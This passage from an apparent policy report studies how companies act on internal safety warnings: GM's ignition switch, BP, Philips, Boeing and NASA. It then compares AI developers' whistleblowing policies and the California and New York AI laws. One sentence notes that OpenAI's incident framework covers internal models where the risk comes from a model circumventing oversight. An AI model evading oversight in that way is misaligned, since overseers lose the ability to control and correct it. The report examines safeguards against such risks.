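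Etienne used about 60 interviews with safety managers, trade associations and regulators in the French and British chemical and oil industries to explore why protection seems to work less well for companies than for individual employees. He examined the meetings and other protected channels through which companies share information about incidents. These "safe spaces" tended to be fragile, because a regulator's promise of leniency does not stop competitors from exploiting what they hear or remove the public's claim to know. A controller who fears losing her licence needs an assurance from only one agency, whereas a refinery that admits to a leak also has to worry about its rivals, its neighbours and the courts.

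Too much legal protection can also remove a company's reason to prevent harm. Guerrero and Innes compared industries in US states with different self-audit laws from 1989 to 2003. Toxic pollution tended to fall where a state kept audit documents confidential or offered limited immunity. Pollution and government inspections both rose where immunity was more sweeping. The states chose their own laws, so legislatures that already favoured polluting industries may have been more likely to grant sweeping immunity. Still, the pattern matches Arlen and Kraakman's argument against full immunity.

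The evidence that penalties silence people is therefore compatible with the evidence that inspections prompt disclosure. *Coerced Confessions* found both effects in one programme, where facilities disclosed more after enforcement and also when they had immunity for what they disclosed. Pressure seems to help most when companies are penalised for failing to look or to act, and to do most damage when the person who speaks up is penalised, because that person can usually avoid the penalty by saying nothing.

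The table lists the main studies. Those marked "disclosure or correction" have direct evidence of someone reporting or fixing a problem, while those marked "harm or violations" lack the data to trace what happened to any particular finding.

| Study | Source of pressure | Outcome measured | Kind of outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, California | Random inspection | Injuries | Harm or violations | 9% fewer |
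| Federal lottery, described by Arnold Ventures | Random selection for inspection | Injuries with days off work | Harm or violations | 3% fewer; not quite statistically significant |
| Toffel, *Coerced Confessions* | Recent enforcement | Violations companies disclosed to EPA | Disclosure or correction | More disclosure; immunity also raised it |
| *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* | Inspections and enforcement | Violations companies disclosed to EPA | Disclosure or correction | No evidence of an increase |
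| Short and Toffel | Heavy surveillance | Keeping a promise to self-regulate | Disclosure or correction | More follow-through; less if the promise came under explicit threat |
| Johnson | Press release about another firm's fine | Violations at nearby firms | Harm or violations | 73% fewer |
| Heese and colleagues | Loss of a local newspaper | Violations and penalties | Harm or violations | Violations up 1.1%, penalties up 15% |
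| Dyck and colleagues | Foreign press coverage | Reversal of shareholder abuses | Disclosure or correction | Reversal more likely |
| Haunschild and Rhee | Regulator-prompted instead of voluntary recall | Later involuntary recalls | Disclosure or correction | Less learning from forced recalls |
| Chen and colleagues | Investors' reaction to a recall | Share price | Neither | Larger fall after proactive recalls |
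| Mukherjee and colleagues | A rival's recall | Timing of recalls | Disclosure or correction | 73% of recalls in clusters |
| Danish air traffic control | Immunity for reporters, with a duty to report | Incident reports | Disclosure or correction | From about 15 to more than 900 a year |
| Guerrero and Innes | State protection for self-audits | Toxic pollution | Harm or violations | Lower with limited immunity, higher with sweeping immunity |

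## What inquiries found at General Motors, Philips and Boeing

After a disaster, investigators can often obtain internal files that researchers rarely see, and use them to work out who first noticed a fault, how the organisation classified it and what eventually made somebody act.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180 others. It happened while operators were restarting a unit whose blowdown system, a safety outlet for excess vapour and liquid, discharged into the open air. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the federal Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, found that the system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Staff logged five of them as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. A vapour cloud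 can explode as well as pollute, but when staff report it only as pollution, nobody has a reason to ask what would have happened if it had caught fire.

Operators had also stopped seeing high levels in the unit's main tower as a warning sign. They filled the tower above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of the start-ups over the previous five years, and in nearly half they left it there for over an hour. Nobody reported this, and BP's computer program for flagging such excursions was not fully working and did not record high levels in the tower.

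Other warnings did reach senior managers. A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion predicted that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". It also listed as a risk that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. In February, the refinery's managers had briefed two BP vice-presidents on worn equipment, budget cuts and three deaths the year before. The refinery's leader had objected to a proposed 25 per cent budget cut, and got less than half of it restored. BP's executives considered stepping in but decided against it because the rate of personal injuries had improved. That rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, so it is a poor measure of the chance of an explosion.

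Staff told consultants shortly before the explosion that managers put off maintenance because injuries counted against them straight away, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come later, "on someone else's watch". A manager who expects to move on in two years has to find the money for a repair now but will probably be gone by the time an accident happens. The repair may therefore wait even if the delay would lose the company money.

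### The ignition switch at General Motors

From 2002, General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM did not recall any of the cars for this fault until February 2014, and has acknowledged 15 deaths.

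Two accounts draw on GM's files. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, wrote the first for GM's board. As Insurance Journal (2014) noted, he also chaired Jenner & Block, one of GM's outside law firms. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The second is a statement of facts that GM admitted in September 2015, when prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. It accompanies the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) and supplies the dates in the table.

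| Date | Signal | Who received it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2002 | Supplier confirms that the switch turns too easily | The engineer in charge of the switch | He puts it into production |
| November 2004 to March 2005 | Drivers report engines cutting out | Engineers responsible for new cars | They take no action |
| Summer 2005 | The same fault in cars already sold | Safety investigators and the first recall meeting | They decide it is not a safety concern |
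| April 2006 | Complaints from GM employees | The switch engineer | He orders a stronger switch but keeps the old part number |
| Spring 2007 | The regulator asks why airbags are failing to deploy | Safety investigators | They list the issue for a recall meeting but do not follow it up |
| May 2009 | A supplier's crash data show the power recorded as off | An investigator, a company lawyer and an airbag engineer | GM announces no recall |
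| July 2011 | GM's lawyers present a pattern of crashes | The head of investigations and his boss | They assign an investigator |
| March to May 2012 | Engineers measure weak switches in scrapyards | Investigators, lawyers and a vice-president | They continue studying the problem |
| April 2013 | A crash victim's lawyer shows that the switch has changed | The switch engineer and GM's lawyers | GM hires an expert |
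| October 2013 | The supplier's documents confirm the change | Investigators, then the recall committees | GM decides on a recall on 31 January 2014 |

The decision in 2005 that the fault was not a safety matter did the most damage. Engineers knew that the cars stalled, but Valukas told the Senate that those investigating in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key also disabled the airbags (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*). He wrote in his report, quoted by GM Authority (2014), that staff saw the switch as a "customer convenience" issue. Committees then weighed each possible repair against its cost and rejected them all because none made "an acceptable business case". Neither of the two "best solutions" put to one committee in March 2005 involved improving the switch itself (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors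 of General Motors Company*).

As with the hypothetical cooling pump in the first section, the switch's low classification meant that it did not get the investigation that might have justified a higher one. An engineer dealing with an inconvenience has no need to list everything that loses power when the key turns. Yet some GM employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work with the ignition off. In 2005, the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous enough to justify a repair whatever it cost, but his colleagues overruled him.

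Scattered information explains much of this, but staff were also managing what the regulator would see. GM's first notice to dealers, in February 2005, warned of a possible "stall", but the bulletin that replaced it that December left the word out. GM admitted that its head of investigations ordered the omission to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, which was known to be sensitive to stalling. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes a wider practice of avoiding words that might invite scrutiny. A dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would miss the relevant one. Over nine years, only about 430 customers received the small key insert that the bulletin recommended.

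The prospect of regulation made GM's records worse, as the theory of fines for recorded defects predicts. NHTSA accepted that stalls were not always safety defects, so using the word "stall" would not by itself have forced a recall, but it might have led someone to ask about the airbags more than a year earlier.

People outside GM were the first to link the switch's position to the airbags. A Wisconsin state trooper did so after examining a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers and finding the switch out of position. He also found GM's own bulletin, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM had an electronic copy of his report in 2007. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that year.

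### Twenty months after the cause was known

By the spring of 2012, ignorance of the ignition defect could no longer explain GM's delay. Engineers had gone to a scrapyard, noticed how little effort it took to turn one car's ignition, and measured it with fish-weighing scales from a tackle shop. Better equipment confirmed the result in May. The law gave GM five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA, and GM missed that deadline by about 20 months.

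The people involved wanted an affordable repair, enough parts and a complete explanation to give NHTSA. They could not explain why later cars were unaffected, because the engineer who had quietly strengthened the switch in 2006 told them he had made no relevant change. These were real difficulties, but a company can warn drivers before it settles every detail of the repair. Meanwhile, GM's dealers kept certifying used cars with the weak switch as safe. Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the five-day deadline, so prosecutors had to charge GM with concealment and fraud.

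GM's procedures also left the decision to people who had not formally received the case. Only a committee of three vice-presidents could declare a safety defect, and even the safety director could not notify NHTSA without its decision. In May 2012, a vice-president brought in to push the investigation along heard that the switch was the cause and asked for more scientific confirmation. The confirmation came within days, but nobody put the case into the recall process, which led to the committee, until November 2013.

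Lawsuits did more than the regulator's questions to keep the investigation going. A GM lawyer who handled airbag claims worried that the safety investigators were paying too little attention to them, and in July 2011 the legal department took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the investigators. The investigation had made little progress by the following March, so the same lawyer called another meeting, and the trip to the scrapyard followed two weeks later.

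GM's engineers traced the fault to the ignition switch a year before the crucial testimony in a lawsuit by a dead woman's family. Tim Murphy, the subcommittee's chairman, nevertheless credited the family with that discovery at a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). In the testimony, in April 2013, the family's lawyer showed the responsible engineer X-rays of an old and a new switch, which exposed a secret change made in 2006. The engineer denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference.

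The same lawsuit then slowed GM's response. GM's lawyers hired an outside expert to study the switch, and the company's investigator understood that he should wait for the result. The engineer recalled telling two supervisors what he had found and being advised to leave it to the legal department. In July 2012, a newly hired lawyer had asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the car. They replied that the engineers were still looking for a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. GM settled the family's case for $5 million in August 2013, more than two months before the first recall meeting.

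Press attention also had different results at different times. After journalists reported in 2005 that the Cobalt could switch itself off, two safety executives drove one and found that a knee could switch it off. GM responded with advice about key rings and told reporters that there was no safety concern. In February 2014, reporters criticised GM for recalling only some of the affected models, and the company added others within three weeks. By then, GM had conceded that the fault was a safety defect, so leaving the same switch in other cars was much harder to defend. The recall eventually covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States.

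Critics doubted how far an inquiry commissioned by GM could be trusted. Diana DeGette, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that Valukas had cleared GM's most senior people and had not fully explained why the company treated stalling as harmless. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group, objected that nothing in his report showed that investigators had asked a GM safety official about death reports she might have reviewed. In its press release *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014), GM announced that the report had revealed no conspiracy or cover-up. Fifteen months later, GM admitted failing to disclose a deadly defect and misleading customers.

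The two accounts agree on most of the events, and Valukas did report that staff avoided certain words. They differ mainly in how much weight they give to ignorance and to intent. GM had an interest in the explanation based on ignorance, and prosecutors in the one based on intent. Both can be right about different years, since GM seems to have misunderstood the airbag problem in 2005 but not in late 2012.

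After the recall, GM dismissed or lost 15 employees, hired more safety investigators and set up a programme that encouraged staff to report hazards. It also forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor. Because these changes followed a scandal, they are not evidence that GM would have reformed its reporting channel on its own.

### Foam complaints at Philips

In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea machines because the foam that muffled their noise could break down, and users could inhale particles or gases from it. Philips started the recall itself, so a study that classified recalls by who began them would count it as voluntary.

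FDA inspectors who visited the company's Pennsylvania site later that year found that the recall had come years after the first warnings. Philips had discussed degrading foam with its supplier in 2015. The inspectors listed 14 tests and assessments from 2016 onwards that showed the company knew of the problem, but it opened no formal corrective action until 2019. When the inspectors searched the complaint files since 2008 for words such as "particles", "foam" and "black", they got more than 220,000 results. Many of those complaints may have been unrelated to the foam, but running the same search and reading a sample of the results would have given Philips a reason to investigate sooner.

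At Philips, unlike at GM, engineers identified the right component early on. Warnings from the testing staff seem to have stalled before reaching formal corrective action. Philips also treated the complaints as separate repairs, which obscured how many there were.

FDA had little evidence of the problem in its own database. Device makers normally have 30 days to report a serious malfunction, but Philips had sent FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam before April 2021. By the end of 2023, FDA had received more than 100,000, including some about deaths. Much of the increase came from publicity and from Philips reviewing its old files, and a report does not prove that the foam caused the harm. Philips has said its later tests found appreciable harm unlikely for most devices, but FDA considered the testing inadequate.

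In April 2024, a federal court approved an agreement that restricted Philips's sales of new sleep apnoea machines in the United States until the company met a list of requirements. The inspections revealed how long Philips had waited and so made the agreement easier to justify, though they did not start the recall.

### Warnings at Boeing

Boeing employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In December 2015, an engineer asked colleagues whether new flight-control software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The software was vulnerable, but Boeing kept the design. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated the software.

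In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. His warning went directly to someone who could stop the line, so it was not diluted on the way, but Boeing kept the line running. The official investigations did not trace either crash to the factory, so his warning is weaker evidence of a missed chance than the engineer's question. It seems more relevant given what happened at the same factory five years later.

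On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a new 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that workers at Renton had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *NTSB finds Boeing failures caused door plug blowout on 737 Max 9*, nobody had properly documented the repair, so no warning reached Boeing's quality inspectors and they did not know there was anything to check.

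Broderick's *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings* describes wider, chronic faults that both Boeing and the FAA knew about. The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to ensure that Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" departures from its requirements (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). This suggests that outside pressure is not enough on its own, since the FAA had inspectors, audits and the power to stop deliveries, and still let the faults continue. An inspection that only adds another finding to the queue has little consequence for a company, so it may add almost nothing to the pressure to fix what staff have already reported.

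The FAA acted more forcefully after the panel blew out. It increased its oversight at Renton and capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025. A production cap, unlike a fine of a few million dollars, costs Boeing more the longer the faults last. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, credited Boeing's new chief executive with many safety improvements but thought more was needed (OPB, 2025).

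Seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel published its review of Boeing's safety culture, which Congress had ordered because of the earlier crashes. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff. It also found employees who doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect them. The panel had started work in 2023, so these doubts were not simply a reaction to the accident.

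Boeing employees filed more reports through the company's internal channel after the blowout. Boeing had paused work to discuss quality and asked employees to speak up, so greater trust is only one possible reason for the increase. The increase also does not show whether managers dealt with the extra reports.

Some pressure on internal inspectors appears to have remained. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's authorised safety staff to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Boeing's safety management system was voluntary at the time of the accident, but Part 5 will make one compulsory.

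### The cracks that grounded the shuttles

Internal reports can also stop work without anyone outside asking. In June 2002, an inspector preparing the space shuttle *Atlantis* noticed hairline cracks in a metal liner inside a fuel line. Engineers checked the other three shuttles and found cracks in them too. A loose piece of metal could have been drawn into an engine, so NASA suspended launches across the fleet until it had repaired the liners. Flights resumed in October.

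No regulator licensed shuttle flights, and no accident or newspaper story had prompted the inspection. This finding was easier to act on than the one at GM because anyone could see a crack once the inspector pointed to it, the shuttles were already on the ground, and NASA itself would have borne the loss of a crew and an irreplaceable vehicle. The memory of the *Challenger* disaster in 1986 and the inquiry that followed may also have influenced managers, so even this case may not have been free of outside pressure.

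The delay pushed back a flight by *Columbia*, which launched in January 2003. Foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew. NASA had grounded its fleet over one internal finding and, within eight months, failed to pursue another. The cracks that grounded the fleet were new, whereas foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster and managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue.

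GM is also a partial example. The engineer who strengthened the switch in 2006 had received many complaints from other employees, and the facts GM admitted include no outside demand for the change. Internal reports therefore made new cars safer. But because the engineer hid the change, the reports did not help people who already owned the cars, and later investigators were confused for years.

Refusals can be harder to find in inquiry reports than compliance. When BP ordered its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 per cent in 1999, the head of one refinery judged the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. The CSB report mentions him in one sentence and devotes many pages to Texas City, which made nearly the full cut.

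### What an inquiry cannot count

Inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, so they nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. They have no reason to examine warnings that led to a repair. The CSB cites research concluding that, in major accidents, people in the organisation usually knew of the failures beforehand. That finding does not show how often organisations with such knowledge prevent an accident.

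In an invented example, two companies each receive 1,000 serious internal warnings. The first acts on 950 of them unprompted, and the second on 500. Four per cent of the ignored warnings end in disaster, and none of the others do.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings acted on unprompted | 950 | 500 |
| Warnings ignored | 50 | 500 |
| Disasters | 2 | 20 |
| Share of disasters with an ignored warning | 100% | 100% |

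Inquiries into the two companies would all reach the same findings, even though one responds to warnings far better than the other. The companies do differ in their number of disasters, but disasters are too rare for a reliable comparison, and in practice companies also differ in how dangerous their work is and how many warnings they receive.

Hindsight adds another bias. *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010), a study of two unreported incidents at a French chemical plant, points out that many failures appear important only after the fact. Valukas's team knew that a switch had killed people, so it could pick out the few documents that mentioned the switch from the 41 million it collected. The engineers of 2005 did not have that knowledge. This excuses some of the early mistakes at GM, though not the delay after May 2012.

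GM's own figures suggest that it handled most defects much faster than the ignition switch. In November 2013, it showed NHTSA slides in which the average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 in 2012. Once a case entered the formal recall process, a decision took 13 days on average. The ignition switch decision took 87 days from the first recall meeting, held that November, after 804 days of formal investigation.

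But the averages include only problems that ended in a recall. GM's managers ruled in 2005 that the switch was not a safety concern, which removed it from the process. A similar defect closed without a recall in 2012 would not have lengthened that year's average. GM also meant the slides to reassure a regulator that had recently accused it of being slow to act, and they do not show how many of the recalls began after a question from NHTSA.

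To measure how often organisations act unprompted, a researcher would have to choose the findings before knowing how they turned out. She could draw 200 serious reports at random from one year of a company's files, including those that managers had closed as harmless. Engineers who did not know the outcomes could judge which reports needed action. She could then check whether the company acted and, if so, whether anyone outside had asked first. The sample would still miss anything that staff never logged, such as three of the earlier incidents at Texas City.

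## What AI developers' policies and the law require

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to publish rules for handling safety concerns from their own staff. A company may not do what these documents promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in its safety framework to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. A written policy still matters because it sets out who reads a report, how soon they should reply and whether the board might hear of it, and staff deciding whether to speak up may have little other information.

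### Two routes at OpenAI

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, this followed a public dispute that July over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures.

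The current version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, covers employees, contractors and interns. It separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies. A safety concern is a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm. Examples include weak safeguards and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks.

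| Step | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, or Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No deadline |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance and subject experts, in a review that is not a formal investigation |
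| What they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, with enough information? |
| Reply to the reporter | Update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice once the review is over, with no deadline |
| Board access | Possibly the Audit Committee, if serious | The Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |
| Later check | Possibly, 30 to 45 days after closing, for retaliation, harassment and similar complaints | None stated |

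An engineer who finds that a team skipped a required safety test may not know whether it was intentional until somebody investigates. If it was, her report is classed as misconduct and she should hear back within 30 days. A team's misreading of the rule is instead classed as a safety concern, which has no response deadline, although the model is equally untested. As with the ignition switch at General Motors, the initial classification determines how thoroughly the problem is investigated.

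OpenAI says it separates the two because safety questions need a lot of context and staff can disagree about them in good faith. This is a fair point, since an investigator trained to find rule-breakers may be badly placed to judge an ambiguous test result. But the safety review mainly checks whether the right people made the decision, and Compliance can end it by concluding that senior managers knew about the risk and accepted it. Aviation's Part 5 also lets managers accept a risk, but it requires the company to identify in advance which levels of management may do so. OpenAI's policy lets Compliance and its experts decide who should hear about a concern, and sets no level of severity at which they must tell the board.

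OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, helps a colleague to report or refuses to take part in misconduct, and makes such retaliation punishable by dismissal. Staff may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, which is reasonable, although a manager could describe a punishment that way. OpenAI (2026) explained when it published the policy that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, subject to the legal right to make protected disclosures.

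*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI, a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 version and found that the new one addressed eight of them at least partly. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived. AIWI counts the deadlines for acknowledgements and updates among the main improvements, but they appear only in the misconduct procedure. It found no route for appeals and no direct way for someone dissatisfied with how their report was handled to reach the board's safety committee. It also doubts that the promise against retaliation gives staff any enforceable protection beyond existing law, because most US technology companies reserve the right to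 dismiss employees at will.

### What the other developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing severe risks from its models. Employees can report these anonymously through an outside contractor's system. AIWI notes that other policies, not public at the time, covered other violations of law and other misconduct. Because this channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, employees can't use it to report breaches of a commitment that Anthropic has removed from that document. Anthropic replaced the Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version in February 2026.

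Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a no-retaliation clause, which covers employees and its extended workforce. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, has no public policy of its own and has not explained why, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not yet published a whistleblowing policy. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish one.

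The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed developers about their policies. Google reported the strongest deadlines. It said it acknowledges reports within 7 days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators if it misses a deadline. xAI described a private policy that explicitly covers only violations of law and sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI said the staff who handle whistleblowing reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Outsiders cannot check these answers against policies that the companies keep private.

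Outside pressure may have influenced what the companies published. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, welcomed Anthropic's decision because it appeared to come without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. But California had passed a law on AI whistleblowers that September, and it took effect at the start of 2026. OpenAI's revised policy appeared less than two weeks later. The timing is consistent with a response to the law, but the companies may have planned to publish anyway. At least one developer resisted the campaign for publication, and Koch said it sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

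### How a concern becomes an incident

A concern about a model may also reveal an incident that OpenAI must report to a government. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, outlines how this should work.

OpenAI can learn of a potential incident from automated monitoring, an employee, user feedback, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan to decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams contain the incident if necessary and look for its root cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and may write a retrospective if it thinks one is needed. It also checks whether the law or a voluntary commitment calls for an external report. If it must report, it sends the authorities information from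 the investigation and repair within the legal deadline.

These steps closely match those in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI commits to following a plan, but its public account leaves out details such as the thresholds, severity levels, internal deadlines and who can declare an incident, so outsiders cannot predict what it will do. The incident section lists escalation by employees as one source of warnings, but it does not explain when Compliance must pass a safety concern to the response teams. If Compliance treats a concern as a disagreement about policy, the incident process may never start.

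The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. OpenAI's incident response plan is broader than the reporting laws, so it may cover events the company has no duty to report.

### Marks for paperwork

Before OpenAI revised its policy, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight developers from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups. The table shows the average score in each group for five of the developers.

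| Criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The three leading companies score well for letting staff report AI risks but badly for how they handle those reports. No company earned a point for letting reporters appeal, or for measuring outcomes such as how long investigations take and how often retaliation occurs. Without those measurements, a company might not notice that its channel had stopped working, as happened with some of the corporate hotlines that Soltes tested.

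Some of the scores are hard to interpret, so a difference of a tenth of a point between the leaders means little. Anthropic received 0 for making its policy accessible but 10 for anonymous two-way reporting, so the institute must have given credit for something other than a published policy. Google received 0 for acknowledging reports within a week, although it claimed in the survey to do so. OpenAI also received 0 on that criterion but would probably score higher now, at least for misconduct.

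AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compared the channels that seven developers had disclosed. It found wide differences in what staff could report, how well each company protected them and how independent the review was.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published, not their whistleblowing policies. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest possible standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" lost marks. For each part of the framework, one researcher made the initial ratings and two others checked them for consistency.

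The median framework scored 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34, followed by OpenAI with 33, while Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Governance, the part most relevant to escalation, covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49 per cent on governance, OpenAI 35, xAI 16, Meta 15 and Google DeepMind 12. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto on a step such as pausing development.

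Google led the whistleblowing scores, but Google DeepMind did badly in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues. They considered only the safety framework, so they gave no credit for Google's code of conduct or survey answers.

Low scores do not prove that a company handles warnings badly. The researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it publishes, and that their criteria test whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The ratings cover the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic has since replaced. Their most useful result may be that a company would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent on governance if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had already made on each criterion. Most of these companies could therefore promise much more about who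 decides by copying existing commitments.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 was the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds one chapter to the state's business code and another to its labour code. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

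New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York entries in the table come mainly from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. For California, the deadlines come from Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and the duties towards reporters and directors come from AIWI. An analysis of the bill by the California Legislature is the source for the penalty and the exclusion of contractors.

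| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Risk assessments for internal use of models | Confidential summaries to the state | Confidential summaries, every three months unless agreed otherwise |
| Anonymous channel for staff | Required | None |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | None |
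| Reports to officers and directors | Quarterly | None |
| Protection from retaliation | Certain employees, but not contractors | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law is stricter than California's about reporting to the government, but it doesn't protect the people most likely to notice a problem. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts included whistleblower protections and third-party audits, but the final act does not. California regulates the internal channel itself. Officers and directors must be told about staff reports every quarter, whether or not a manager thinks the board should know.

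AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with California's requirements and found that the policy does not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to directors, the yearly notice to staff of their rights or the separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these in practice, and the law binds it whatever its policy contains. But an employee who read only the policy would not know to expect monthly updates. OpenAI's wording might also matter in a dispute, because the updates concern the progress of an investigation and OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. A court might disregard that label, but staff should not have to sue to learn whether they are entitled to updates.

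As with medical device reports, New York's 72-hour reporting period can start before a company finishes triage. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe one has. The developer may have to notify the state before it knows the cause, but it can file an amended report later.

The fines are small relative to large developers' revenue. New York's act defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for a first violation cannot exceed 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the clause that sets these fines applies only to large developers.

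New York can also fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which gives the company a reason to write a vague one. A company can plainly break a promise to suspend a test within a day of a serious warning, but it can hardly break a promise to consider suspending the test "as appropriate". The state could object to such wording because the act requires frameworks to describe the company's procedures "in detail", but Stelling and colleagues found it in most frameworks.

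### Protection for the person who reports

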